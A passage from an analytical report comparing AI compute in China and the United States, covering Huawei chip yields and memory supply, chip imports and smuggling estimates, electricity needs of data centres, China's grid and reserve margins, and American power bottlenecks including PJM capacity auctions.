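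The first folded Ascend is due in 2030, and it will be much harder to make than a phone chip. A two-layer stack needs two good dies. If 70% of the small dies work, 49% of random pairs will. At a 12% yield, only one or two pairs in a hundred would. Huawei could test dies before joining them, but joining them can also fail. Heat is another obstacle, because an AI chip draws hundreds of watts, compared with perhaps 10 for a phone processor, and stacking concentrates that heat in a smaller area. Abundant electricity doesn't help remove it. A folded chip would also still use more energy than a true 1.4 nm chip. Nvidia's Feynman chips, due sooner, in 2028, will reportedly stack circuits made on a 1.6 nm process.

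### Chips and computing from abroad

Licensed imports could add more compute than any likely improvement at Huawei. McGuire estimated that 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than its own factories could supply until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so 3 million of them would provide more than three times the compute of Huawei's output for the year. Actual deliveries have been far smaller, but AsiaOne reported that 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in November. Those chips equal about two-thirds of Huawei's annual output in compute.

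McGuire said China's earlier refusal of the weaker H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better chips. Beijing has since held back large imports of the H200 too, which suggests it also wants to protect the market for domestic chips, even if that leaves China with considerably less compute.

Smugglers bring finished chips into China as well as memory. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that they brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Smuggled memory can matter more, because a small stack completes a much more valuable chip. Epoch AI considers an extreme case in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it gets from Chinese makers, at a cost of more than $40 billion. Huawei's output would rise to about 11 million H100-equivalents, still only 11% of Nvidia's.

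Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries, which the November 2026 rule now restricts. Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, normally puts out a major release every six months. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reports that Moonshot expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. If the gap depended only on compute, a doubling would mean that about half of Moonshot's compute comes from abroad. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reports that American AI companies are also clamping down on distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers. This could slow Moonshot too, so chips might not account for all of a future delay.

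Chips rented abroad run on foreign electricity, so they do not use China's surplus power. Moving the work to China would use that surplus, but Moonshot evidently does not expect to find enough chips there to do so without delay.

### The power that a year's chips need

SemiAnalysis's estimate for CloudMatrix, 1.46 kilowatts per chip, gives a rough figure for Huawei's whole output:

1.5 million chips × 1.46 kilowatts = 2.2 gigawatts

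This figure may be slightly high for the Ascend 950, because the 950PR card is rated for less power than the 910C in CloudMatrix. With a PUE of 1.2, the total including cooling is about 2.6 gigawatts.

China plans to add an average of 300 gigawatts of generating capacity a year from 2026 to 2030, and Huawei's chips would need less than 1% of one year's addition. Even if only a tenth of that new capacity could be relied on at any time, the chips would need 9% of that tenth. Running all of them constantly for a year would use about 23 billion kilowatt-hours, or 0.2% of what China generated in 2025. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would need about another 0.9 gigawatts, including cooling.

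To match Nvidia's output with the same mix of chips, Huawei would have to make 26 times as many, or about 39 million. These would need 57 gigawatts, or almost 70 with cooling, which is close to a quarter of the capacity China plans to add in a year. Huawei is much further from making that many chips than China is from powering them, though powering them would strain even China's power industry. At the yields in the earlier example, production would take SMIC's entire advanced capacity for more than two years, and CXMT and XMC can supply enough HBM for only 240,000 chips this year.

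### Whether the shortage is temporary

Critics argue that the controls speed up the growth of the Chinese chip industry they are meant to hold back. A Chinese company that cannot buy Nvidia's chips has to buy from Huawei or Cambricon, which gives those suppliers revenue, user feedback and a reason to expand. The controls also give the Chinese government a stronger reason to pay for chip factories.

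Investment has surged. Patel and colleagues report that Huawei's spending on chipmaking equipment rose from almost nothing in 2022 to $7.3 billion in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. SiCarrier, a toolmaker linked to Huawei, has raised $2.8 billion. Tom's Hardware names three Chinese companies developing machines to assemble HBM. TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) reported in January that government policy was accelerating work on HBM at CXMT and another memory maker, JHICC, though both were still in early testing. The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026) describes Huawei as leading Beijing's drive for self-sufficiency, with the goal of making Ascend chips able to run every AI model.

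Huawei is also designing its own memory. *Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in February 2027 the company will present an HBM design with a data connection twice as wide as that of HBM4, the latest standard. A conference paper can show that a design works, but CXMT has had difficulty making HBM stacks in large numbers.

CXMT's history only partly supports the argument. The city of Hefei helped found the company in 2016, six years before the chip controls, and the city's investment funds paid for about 80% of the first phase. CXMT did not make an annual profit until 2025. China was therefore already willing to spend heavily on memory, and the controls may have added urgency to the effort more than they created it. Wang and colleagues also find that the prospectus for CXMT's stock market listing discloses no HBM project, which is consistent with the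 company earning more from ordinary memory.

Patel and colleagues think the controls have limited Chinese production far more than they have encouraged it. They argue that without the controls, Huawei would have had the memory for several million chips in 2026, and Chinese companies would already be running their models on Ascend chips at scale. Their estimate for SMIC makes this view plausible for the short run. Over a longer period, money and practice can overcome the low yields, but the lack of EUV machines will probably last beyond 2030.

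In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030, China processes 2 million memory wafers a month and uses 30% of them for HBM, 18 times as many as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year. That is at least half of what Nvidia is making in 2026, but only 12 to 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. At the energy efficiency of Huawei's current chips, each year's output would need another 30 to 45 gigawatts, not counting cooling. More efficient chips would need less, but China's ability to build power stations quickly would still matter far more than it does now, when a year's chips need about 2 gigawatts.

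## How much of China's electricity can reach AI data centres

China's power stations produced about 1,200 gigawatts on average in 2025, and the AI chips Huawei is making in 2026 will need about 2.6 gigawatts, including cooling. But a data centre needs power at its own site at every hour, delivered through a local substation with enough spare capacity to supply it.

### From the power station to the chip

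China had 3,890 gigawatts of generating capacity at the end of 2025, according to CGTN (2026), a state broadcaster. The average plant produced as much as it would in 3,119 hours at full output, or about 36% of its maximum over the year's 8,760 hours. Wind and solar farms lower this average. Xinhua's *China's newly installed wind, solar power capacity up 22 pct in 2025* (2026) reports that they made up 47.3% of capacity but 22% of output. Allowing for farms that opened during the year, they produced about 16% of their maximum, compared with about 46% for all other plants, mostly coal, hydro and nuclear.

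If a developer builds 1 gigawatt of wind and solar capacity for a data centre and it performs at the national average, it will supply 160 megawatts, averaged over a year. With a PUE of 1.2, about 133 megawatts of that reach the computing equipment, enough for 91,000 Ascend chips at CloudMatrix's 1.46 kilowatts each. On a windless night, the chips would need power from batteries, a coal plant or another region.

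Older buildings use more of their supply for cooling. *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres* (Yuan, 2025) gives an average PUE of 1.48 for China at the end of 2023. At that level, a 1-gigawatt connection leaves 676 megawatts for computing. *China's data center capacity set to top 60 GW by 2030* (Selvaraju, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the national computing hubs now require a PUE of 1.2, which leaves 833 megawatts. Inner Mongolia is cold enough for outside air to cool a data centre for nearly ten months a year, but Yuan warns that cooling also takes water, which is scarce in the west and north.

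Most of the electricity from China's new power stations will go to factories, homes and electric cars. If the 1,500 gigawatts planned for 2026 to 2030 generate as much per gigawatt as today's plants, they will add about 3.4 trillion kilowatt-hours a year by 2030. In Xinhua's *China's annual power consumption increase to reach around 600 bln kWh* (2026), an energy official forecasts that annual consumption will rise by 600 billion kilowatt-hours each year, or 3 trillion over the five years. The International Energy Agency's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth* forecasts a slightly smaller rise of 520 billion each year. Both forecasts already include data centres, so the plan has room for them.

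### What a reserve margin of 80 to 100% means

A reserve margin is the capacity a grid has beyond its peak demand, as a share of that peak. David Fishman, an expert on Chinese electricity quoted in *AI experts return from China stunned* (Roytburg, 2025), says that China's national margin has never fallen below 80 to 100%. He says that American regional grids have margins of about 15%, and that China treats AI data centres as a way to "soak up oversupply".

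The margin depends heavily on how an analyst counts wind and solar farms. Mysteel's *China's summer power load hits record, coal still reigns despite falling share* (2026) puts the summer 2026 peak load at 1,557 gigawatts. The table compares that with capacity at the end of 2025.

| How wind and solar count | Capacity (gigawatts) | Reserve margin |
|---|---|---|
| At full nameplate | 3,890 | 150% |
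| At 16%, their yearly average | 2,340 | 51% |
| Not at all | 2,050 | 32% |

China's margin reaches 80 to 100% only if wind and solar farms deliver 41 to 58% of their nameplate capacity at the moment of peak demand. Solar farms may do so on a sunny afternoon, but demand stays high after sunset. American grid operators usually count only the fraction of wind and solar capacity they expect to have at the peak, so their 15% margin is more comparable to China's 32 to 51%. On that comparison, China's margin is two or three times as large as America's, rather than five to seven times.

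Even without counting wind and solar, and with a 15% margin held in reserve, China would have about 260 gigawatts to spare at peak demand, 100 times what Huawei's 2026 chips need. If a tenth of the remaining plants were also out for repairs or short of water, the spare capacity would fall to about 55 gigawatts.

Supply can also be tight in some provinces when the country as a whole has spare capacity. Sxcoal's *China's power supply stable as summer peak enters critical phase, NEA* reports that Guangdong, Anhui, Henan, Sichuan and Chongqing took special measures to manage periods of tight supply in the summer of 2026. Guangdong can use spare capacity in Inner Mongolia only if the transmission lines between them can carry more power.

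### What data centres use now and may use by 2030

The highest forecast of data centres' electricity use in 2030 is almost three times the lowest. Selvaraju and colleagues, of the consultancy Rystad Energy, count only announced projects. *China's AI Boom Is Rewiring Its Power Grid* (Zhao, Fan and Han, 2026) cites a forecast by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state think tank. *Data center electricity consumption to nearly quadruple by 2030* (China Daily, 2026) reports figures from Wood Mackenzie, another consultancy, and *China's strong power capacity fuels AI boom* (China Daily, 2026) reports figures from the Beijing Institute of Technology. *When power meets computing* (Tian and Jiang) describes a scenario from the research institute of State Grid, the main grid company.

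| Forecaster | 2025 (billion kWh) | 2030 (billion kWh) | Share of China's electricity in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rystad Energy | about 120 | 289 | 2.3% |
| China Academy | 196 | 500 to 700 | up to 5.3% |
| Beijing Institute of Technology | | 526 | 4.8% |
| Wood Mackenzie | about 200 | 774 | 6% |
| State Grid's institute | | 800 | 6 to 7% |

Data centres used between 1.2% and 2% of China's electricity in 2025, depending on the source. The figures are uncertain partly because companies rarely report their data centres' electricity use separately from the rest of their business (Tang, 2026, *4 trends to better understand China's data centers and their electricity demand*). Estimates of capacity vary even more. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) found a 15-fold spread in published figures. Its own estimate, based on more than 1,000 buildings, is just over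 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 in the United States. Selvaraju and colleagues put China's capacity at 32 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

China could supply even the higher amounts. Each percentage point of extra running time at its coal, hydro and nuclear plants would yield about 180 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so three or four points would cover the growth in any of these forecasts. Rui Ma, in *AI's Bottleneck Is Power. The US and China Feel It Differently*, cites an estimate by the bank Macquarie that AI in China will need, through 2030, only 1 to 5% as much power as the country added in the past five years, compared with 50 to 70% for the United States. If Macquarie counted nameplate capacity, China's actual share should be higher, because much of the new capacity is wind and solar, which usually produce well below their rated output, but it would still be modest.

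The forecasts also imply a large supply of chips. If AI chips accounted for all the growth between 2025 and 2030, Rystad Energy's figures would require about 11 million chips that each use as much power as an Ascend 910C, and Wood Mackenzie's about 37 million. Huawei is making 1.5 million in 2026. Ordinary servers will account for some of the growth, but the higher forecasts look hard to reach unless China makes or imports far more AI chips than it does now.

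### Moving data centres to the power

China's best sites for wind and solar are in the north and west, while most of its people and factories are in the east and south-east. Ultra-high-voltage lines carry electricity across the country, but they are expensive, and Yuan reports that provinces still have difficulty trading renewable power with one another. Grid operators in the west therefore reject some of the electricity that wind and solar farms could produce, which is called curtailment. The Strategist reports curtailment rates above 30% in the region.

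Beijing launched "Eastern Data, Western Computing" in 2022 to use this power where it is generated. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) describes it as the country's fourth great transfer project, after those that moved water, electricity and gas in the 2000s. The project has eight hubs and ten clusters of data centres. Damien Ma, of the think tank Carnegie China, finds that the largest clusters are in Inner Mongolia and Ningxia, which are among the regions with the most curtailment. In July 2026 the government also required developers to plan new data centres together with renewable projects, according to *China folds data centers into 15th Five-Year renewable energy plan* (DIGITIMES, 2026).

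Zhongwei, a desert city in Ningxia, is the best-known case of direct supply. Zhao and colleagues report that the state-owned utility Datang opened a 500-megawatt solar farm at a computing park there in May 2026 and plans to add 1.5 gigawatts of wind by the end of the year. Together they should lower the price to 0.36 yuan (5.3 cents) per kilowatt-hour, about 20% below the local average. Investors took this for China's first large direct link between a solar farm and AI, and Datang's shares more than doubled in a month. Datang then warned that it only generated the power and had no combined power-and-computing project in operation.

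In a smaller project in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, Centrin Data (also known as Zhongjin) connected its data centre directly to 200 megawatts of wind, 100 megawatts of solar and a battery. The wind and solar farms provide 848 million kilowatt-hours a year, or 97 megawatts on average, twice the national average for farms of their size. The battery can supply 45 megawatts, less than half of the farms' average output, for only four hours, so the grid has to supply the rest of the data centre's electricity.

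Selvaraju and colleagues confirm that Chinese data centres depend mainly on the grid, where coal plants provide a steady supply. New data centres in the hubs must get at least 80% of their power from renewable sources, but they most commonly comply by buying certificates, which require no physical connection to a wind or solar farm. In Qingyang, Tian and Jiang found that the farms were often more than 100 kilometres from the data centres, and that some farms could not sell their surplus elsewhere.

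Local grids are a more serious limit than national generation. Zhao and colleagues report that a large data centre takes 8 to 24 months to build, while a substation takes three to five years to plan, approve and build. In the coal city of Datong, computing already accounts for 26% of grid load, and in the Gui'an New Area in Guizhou the power authorities had to build a 500-kilovolt substation to double the area's capacity. AI servers' demand can also change within a millisecond, which is hard for a grid to absorb in places such as northern Hebei, where wind and solar make up more than 81% of capacity. Wood Mackenzie expects local grid shortages to push some new data centres outside the official hubs.

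### Which work can run far from its users

Latency is the delay as data travels between a user and a data centre. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre per millisecond, so a round trip to a data centre 1,000 kilometres away takes at least 10 milliseconds, and network equipment adds more. The western programme's target was a latency of no more than 20 milliseconds by 2025. A Reuters report in Malay Mail (2025) quotes a project manager who says many remote sites missed that target.

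Storage, backup and offline analysis can tolerate such delays, while high-frequency trading cannot. Sources disagree about AI inference. The Strategist argues that western centres would respond more slowly to eastern users. Zhao and colleagues write that moving inference out of the east is nearly impossible, yet they report that Ulanqab, with a latency of 4.2 milliseconds to Beijing, handles work as time-sensitive as autonomous driving.

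The objection seems too strong for chatbots. In Huawei's tests on CloudMatrix, each token took up to 50 milliseconds, so a 500-token answer could take 25 seconds. Few users would notice another 20 milliseconds before the answer started. Distance matters more for voice assistants, and for AI agents that must query a distant database many times in a row.

Training does not need a quick connection to users, but the training data has to reach the data centre. An executive at a computing company told Zhao and colleagues that sending a training dataset from east to west could take months, so companies sometimes ship hard drives instead. That is plausible for video, since ten petabytes (10 million gigabytes) would take about three months to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second line. The text for a large language model is perhaps a hundredth of that size and would take about a day. Training therefore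 suits the west well, provided that all the chips for a run are at one site.

Operators have begun to move work between sites to relieve local grids. In a test in December 2025, State Grid and China Telecom moved inference tasks running on 104 AI chips from Shanghai to Fujian within three minutes, without interrupting service. This cut demand in Shanghai by 50 kilowatts, about as much as one and a half CloudMatrix racks use.

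### Why many data centres stood idle

A plan for 2021 to 2023 called for 20% more server racks each year and utilisation above 60%. Local officials built far more than customers wanted. TechSpot reports that companies and governments announced more than 500 projects in 2023 and 2024 and had finished at least 150 by the end of 2024. AIwire's *China's Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025), summarising an investigation by *MIT Technology Review*, reports that up to 80% of the new computing resources were unused. Reuters' sources put utilisation at 20 to 30%, and Reuters counted more than 100 cancelled projects in 18 months, compared with 11 in all of 2023.

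Utilisation figures need careful interpretation because they can measure either the share of racks with tenants or the share of time that processors are busy. The Star's *China sees glut of AI data centres* (2024) cites a figure below 5% for privately held servers, but that figure covers ordinary processors, not AI chips. Everlyn and colleagues call it "lazy" to assume that China's data centres are empty. According to Zhao and colleagues, some sites reach 80% immediately, while others stay at 10 to 20% for years.

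A lack of customers seems to have been the main cause at first. A project manager told Reuters that investors and local governments expected state bodies to rent the capacity and built without checking demand. The Strategist adds that officials used data centres to raise local economic output, and that Guizhou, the programme's showcase, has not made a profit on its own. Remote sites made the problem worse because they lacked fast fibre, skilled staff and nearby users.

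A third cause was that many sites had the wrong kind of chips. TechSpot describes a surplus of computing capacity in central and western China alongside a shortage of chips suited to current inference work. By 2026 this mismatch had become the main problem. Liang's *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* (2026) reports shortages of advanced computing while older and weaker systems sat underused, partly because current software ran poorly on them. In November an executive quoted in Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026) said that surplus and shortage "exist at the same time".

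Rental prices support the same conclusion. CFi.CN's *AI算力持续短缺 算力租赁行业量价齐升* (2026) reports that the monthly rent for an H100 server around Beijing rose from 65,000 yuan in June to 96,000 in November. Customers would not pay 48% more to rent chips from 2022 if the idle systems could do the same work. A shortage of electricity does not explain the idle capacity, much of which was in the regions with the most spare power.

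An idle site could still become useful if better chips arrived, because it already has a building and a grid connection. Sixth Tone compares such sites to "dark fiber", the unused cables that companies laid in an earlier boom and later found customers for. But many older halls would first need new wiring and cooling, because a conventional rack draws perhaps 5 to 10 kilowatts, while a CloudMatrix rack averages 35 and Nvidia's NVL72 rack needs about 145.

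### A national pool of computing

Beijing also wants to connect scattered sites so that customers can rent spare capacity through one service. The industry ministry has licensed at least 7,000 computing centres and aims to link public ones under common standards by 2028. By September 2026 the national platform was connecting regional platforms across all 31 provincial-level regions and had more than 10,000 business users, according to Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026).

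Xinhua puts China's AI computing capacity at 2,185 EFLOP/s in June 2026, up 177% in a year. If that total is for 16-bit calculations, it equals about 2.2 million H100s, 1.4 million of them added in those 12 months. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Chinese companies will make only 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, so the official total probably includes many imported chips or uses a more generous measure of speed.

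The pool could match idle chips with customers, but mainly for inference, because the chips in a training run have to be kept together. Sites that mix Nvidia and Huawei chips also need different software. Chen Yili of the China Academy says users will not have to care which chips they get, but the complaints about software in 2026 suggest this will take time.

### Building the grid quickly

China's largest advantage may be how fast it can add power. Its electricity demand has grown by about 5% a year, so its utilities have kept building. An analyst quoted by Zhao and colleagues contrasts this with two decades of flat demand in the United States. Sxcoal's *China 2026 H2 power demand to rise 5-6% YoY* (2026) reports a forecast of about 400 gigawatts of new capacity in 2026. Everlyn and colleagues cite a build time of 12 months for a 100-megawatt data centre.

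Most of the equipment comes from Chinese factories. SeeTao, a trade site for investors, names China Xidian and TBEA as major makers of transformers for ultra-high-voltage lines, and Pinggao Electric as the leading supplier of switchgear for them. American utilities, by contrast, import many of their transformers. China also makes most of the world's solar panels and batteries. According to Damien Ma, it exported 68 gigawatts of panels in March 2026, more than Spain has installed in total. Yew and Wen describe a floating platform off the southern coast with two wind turbines made by the Chinese company Ming Yang.

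Domestically supplied equipment is still limited and can be expensive. SeeTao reports that bid prices for the first batch of local grid equipment in 2026 rose by 43%, and Tian and Jiang note that storage still costs a lot. State Grid's institute calculates that data centres using 800 billion kilowatt-hours in 2030 would need another 120 gigawatts of reliable capacity, costing more than 2 trillion yuan ($300 billion). That is about a tenth of the 20 trillion yuan China plans to invest in energy by 2030. If a large supply of chips arrived sooner, China would have enough generating capacity for many of them, but some would have to wait for substations.

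## Whether electricity limits the United States

A power shortage in the United States would narrow the compute gap even if Huawei made no extra chips, because some chips American companies buy would sit idle. In the earlier example, state A fell behind once it could power less than 40% of its chips.

### How large the shortage would have to be

With real production figures, the United States could leave far more of its chips unplugged and stay ahead. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's 2026 output at about 23 million H100-equivalents. The United States had 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024, and if it keeps that share of Nvidia's output, American companies will gain about 17 million. Chinese companies will make about 1.1 million, and the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would bring China's gain to 1.7 million. The United States would still add five times as much compute as China with half of its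 new chips unplugged, and would have to leave about 90% unplugged before China added as much.

Efficient chips also let the United States get more computing power from each gigawatt. According to *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* (Gillett, 2026), OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, will draw 1.2 gigawatts at its peak. If the site's power usage effectiveness (PUE) is 1.2, that could run about 500,000 GB200s. Their computing power would equal that of roughly 1.3 million H100s, more than Huawei's whole output for 2026.

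A smaller shortage could still matter if the American lead in AI is short. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, China trails by three to six months through 2028, so a six-month delay to every new American data centre would be at least as long as the lead. American laboratories would still have much more compute than Chinese ones during the delay, but they would lose some of the time that export controls are meant to give them.

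### The case that power is the limit

The fullest case that electricity limits the United States is *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, an early 2025 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) that OpenAI helped to fund. It calls electricity "the most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity. Its main measure is speed-to-power, the time a site has to wait for electricity. In Northern Virginia, the world's largest data-centre market, sites were waiting up to seven years.

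American generating capacity grew by 172 gigawatts between 2010 and the paper's publication, to 1,318 gigawatts, but much of the growth was in wind and solar, while coal plants closed. To estimate firm capacity, CSIS uses the ratings of PJM, the country's largest grid operator, which counts 84% of a coal plant's capacity, 34% of an onshore wind farm's and 13% of a solar farm's. Replacing 1 gigawatt of coal therefore takes about 2.5 gigawatts of wind or 6.5 of solar. By this measure, American capacity has been flat since 2010 and may have fallen. This caused few problems while demand was also flat, but it left almost no spare capacity for data centres.

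New power stations also have to wait to connect to the grid. A grid operator first has to study how each one will change the flow of power and whether the network needs upgrades. Gillett reports that the median wait rose from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023. Operators process applications in the order they arrive, so a valuable project can wait behind many less useful ones. New connections also need transformers, many of which are imported.

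The investment bank Morgan Stanley estimates that the United States will be 47 gigawatts short of power by 2028, even after counting planned on-site gas turbines and restarted nuclear plants, according to *The Mirror Scarcity*, an essay on a University of Washington website. That much power would run about 19 million GB200s, more than three years of Nvidia's production at its 2026 rate. The forecast compares expected supply with the demand companies have planned for, and companies that can't get power would mostly delay their orders rather than buy chips they can't run.

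There is less direct evidence of chips that lack power. CSIS writes that the largest cloud companies cannot get enough electricity for the chips they already own, but it names no company. In the best-known statement, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on a podcast in November 2025 that he might have "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in". He said this was his problem at the time, and that he lacked finished buildings close to power. He did not say how many chips were waiting.

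Other executives also describe power as a limit on what they can build. Gillett quotes Meta's Mark Zuckerberg as saying the company would build bigger training clusters if it could get the energy, and Jensen Huang as saying that every future data centre will be "power-limited". A company short of power has less compute than it wants, but it does not necessarily have idle chips.

### Epoch AI's reply

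Epoch AI answered this case in its December 2025 essay. It concludes that American power supply barely grew for a long period because Americans did not need much more power, although many people take the slow growth as proof that the country cannot build. Electricity prices, adjusted for inflation, were roughly flat for 20 years. If supply had been unable to keep up with demand, prices should have risen.

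The essay then assumes that American AI data centres will need 100 gigawatts in 2030, while most forecasts range from 30 to 80. Meeting that demand would require the country's power capacity to grow by 2 to 3% a year, which it last did in the 1980s.

The first source in the estimate is gas. GE Vernova expects to build 20 gigawatts of turbines a year by 2026 and 24 by 2028, and Siemens plans to increase its annual output from 22 gigawatts to more than 30 over about the same period. Together they would build more than 200 gigawatts of turbines by 2030, not counting those from Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, the third large maker. Grid planners would count on about 80% of a gas plant's capacity at peak demand.

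Epoch AI assumes that the United States will keep installing solar power at the 2024 rate of 40 gigawatts a year, which adds up to 200 gigawatts over five years. It divides this by five to allow for night and cloud, leaving 40 gigawatts for data centres. Batteries can move some of the output into the evening. A developer could also build solar panels, batteries and a backup gas plant beside a data centre and never connect to the grid. One study estimated that such sites in the American Southwest could provide more than 1,000 gigawatts, and that each would take about two years to build. But 2 gigawatts of panels would cover an area the size of Manhattan, and Epoch AI knew of no plans for a gigawatt-scale data centre running mainly on solar power.

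The largest single figure comes from demand response, in which customers use less power when the grid is under strain. Utilities build enough plants to meet demand in the few hours when it is highest, such as on hot afternoons, and some of that capacity is unused for the rest of the year. A data centre that agrees to cut its use in those hours can therefore connect without requiring a new plant.

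Epoch AI cites a study that found room for 76 gigawatts of new data centres if they cut their electricity use by 0.25% over a year. Those cuts equal about 22 hours of full consumption, and the study spreads them over 85 hours, so a data centre would reduce its draw by about a quarter during each hour. With cuts of 1%, there would be room for 126 gigawatts. Very little computing would be lost, and operators of large training runs already know how to stop and restart them after chip failures. Google has agreed to make such cuts in Indiana and Tennessee.

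This also explains why CSIS says the country has effectively no spare capacity while Epoch AI says the grid has too much power most of the time. CSIS is describing the hour of highest demand, while Epoch AI is describing nearly all other hours.

Epoch AI expects companies to pay whatever these options cost, because power is a small part of a data centre's cost compared with its chips. It concludes that power shortages will delay American data centres by months rather than years.

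### What the total depends on

Buyers outside the United States will take some of the 200 gigawatts of gas turbines. The three turbine makers earned between 20% and 40% of their revenue in the United States. If American customers get the same share of the turbines, and planners count 80% of that capacity, new turbines would add 32 to 64 gigawatts by 2030.

| Source | Total by 2030 (gigawatts) | Usable in the United States (gigawatts) |
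|---|---|---|
| Gas turbines | 200, worldwide | 32 to 64 |
| Solar | 200 | 40 |
| Demand response | | 76 |
| All three | | 148 to 180 |

The three sources add up to well over 100 gigawatts. Without demand response, the total is only 72 to 104 gigawatts, and factories, homes and electric cars will need some of that. New plants also have to replace old ones that close. CSIS reports that owners have postponed many coal closures, which helps for now, but more than two-thirds of the coal fleet is at least 40 years old. Epoch AI's conclusion therefore depends heavily on demand response, which Epoch AI acknowledges nobody has tried on anything like the same scale. In PJM's December 2025 auction, customers of every kind offered 7.3 gigawatts of demand response.

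Turbine backlogs also threaten the timetable. CSIS found order books stretching past 2028 and warned that a plant with a turbine ordered in early 2025 was unlikely to start before 2030. Epoch AI says AI companies can outbid other customers for places in the queue or buy smaller turbines derived from jet engines. These smaller turbines take 18 to 24 months from order to operation, compared with 36 to 48 for a large, efficient plant, but in some cases they cost over 50% more.

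Elon Musk's xAI secured power by renting mobile gas generators in Memphis, running turbines before it had permits and importing a gas plant from overseas. But its success is weaker evidence that the whole industry could do the same, because there are only so many turbines to rent. When every company bids for the same ones, prices rise before supply does. Outbidding buyers outside the AI industry works better, since GE Vernova said only a small portion of its backlog was for data centres. Utilities and factories would then have to wait longer.

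Large training runs are harder to supply because they need power in one place. A national surplus does not help a 4-gigawatt site if the local lines can carry only 1 gigawatt. Epoch AI replies that OpenAI and Oracle found several gigawatt-scale sites within about a year, and that companies can split a run between sites. Developers have also moved towards places with power. CSIS expected data-centre capacity to more than double in 29 states, including Louisiana and Mississippi, which had started from nothing and attracted multi-gigawatt projects.

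### The largest grid in 2026

PJM serves 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C., including Northern Virginia. Through auctions, it pays power station owners to promise that their stations will be available when demand is high. In December, PJM (2025) announced that an auction had for the first time left its whole region below its reliability target. In July, PJM (2026) reported a slightly larger shortfall.

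| | December 2025 auction | July 2026 auction |
|---|---|---|
| Period covered | 2027/28 | 2028/29 |
| Shortfall (megawatts) | 6,623 | 6,831 |
| Reserve margin | 14.8% | 14.7% |
| Price per megawatt per day | $333 | $325 |
| New plants and upgrades (megawatts) | 774 | 525 |

A shortfall makes blackouts more likely, not certain. PJM aims for about 20% spare capacity, enough to limit outages from a lack of supply to one event in ten years. With less than 15%, it runs a greater risk of such outages. In September a study for Pennsylvania's utility regulator modelled what could happen by 2030 if data centres keep growing. In its worst case, some customers would lose power on more than 13 days a year (DiGangi, 2026, *PJM faces 2030 reliability crisis if data center load growth continues*).

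The auctions directly test Epoch AI's argument that money will bring new power supply, and the results so far are poor. Prices reached the legal maximum both times, yet new plants and upgrades supplied only 1.3 gigawatts. In the December auction alone, the peak demand forecast had risen by 5.25 gigawatts, almost all of it for data centres. Julia Hoos of the research firm Aurora Energy, quoted in Howland (2026), *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows*, said the system "doesn't work to bring online new capacity".

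But the price cap and PJM's contracts may be as much to blame as the difficulty of building. At $325 per megawatt per day, the promise of capacity for a 1-gigawatt data centre costs about $120 million a year, or 1.4% of the yearly cost of Epoch AI's standard site. Its owner could afford several times as much, but the cap stops the price from rising. *Full of Cold Air*, a SemiAnalysis report (Boswall, Knuhtsen and Ontiveros, 2026), adds that PJM's contracts last one year and begin too soon after the auction for anyone to build a plant in time.

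Faster grid connection would solve only part of the problem. PJM said in December 2025 that projects totalling 57 gigawatts had passed its studies and could start construction. Many had stalled because of local opposition, a lack of financing, or problems with permits or supply chains.

The shortfall may be much smaller than the auctions suggest. Boswall and colleagues rebuilt PJM's model and found another 3.8 gigawatts of reliable capacity in existing plants. PJM's model does not fully account for the extra power that gas turbines produce in cold air, or for the protection against freezing that owners have added since a severe storm in 2022. Utilities have also lowered their forecasts for data centres. Analysts at Jefferies estimate that PJM may now need to buy as little as 0.63 gigawatts in an emergency purchase, down from the 6.8 gigawatts it first planned (Howland, 2026, *PJM's revised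 data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). If the higher capacity estimate and the lower forecasts are both right, the shortfall for 2028/29 disappears.

Some of the projects missing from the lower forecasts were probably never serious, and PJM (2026) has introduced stricter guidelines for judging which projects developers are likely to build. Others may have left because they could not get power. Boswall and colleagues say many developers have given up on PJM and gone elsewhere or plan to generate their own electricity. A data centre that moves from Virginia to Texas still adds to American compute, though the move may delay it.

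Even the emergency purchase has been delayed. PJM planned to take offers from power suppliers in autumn 2026, but on 29 September the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates the wholesale market, suspended the plan for five months to settle who would pay. In October PJM (2026) proposed to start on 1 March 2027 and publish the results in May. It would offer contracts of up to 15 years at an average price of up to $555 per megawatt per day. These terms should suit new plants better than those of the ordinary auction.

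### Building outside the grid, and the voters

Companies have done much of what Epoch AI predicted. Stargate's Abilene site has its own gas plant, and CSIS reports that two gas plants will supply Meta's Louisiana site. Google has bought Intersect, a company that builds solar farms and batteries alongside data centres. Live Science's *Computing power is no longer the AI bottleneck* describes how former Bitcoin mines, which already have large grid connections, are becoming AI data centres. One mining company, Hut 8, signed a $7 billion data centre lease in late 2025. Arshad's *A ‘mismatch in timing’* (2026) reports that some states now require data centres to bring their own power.

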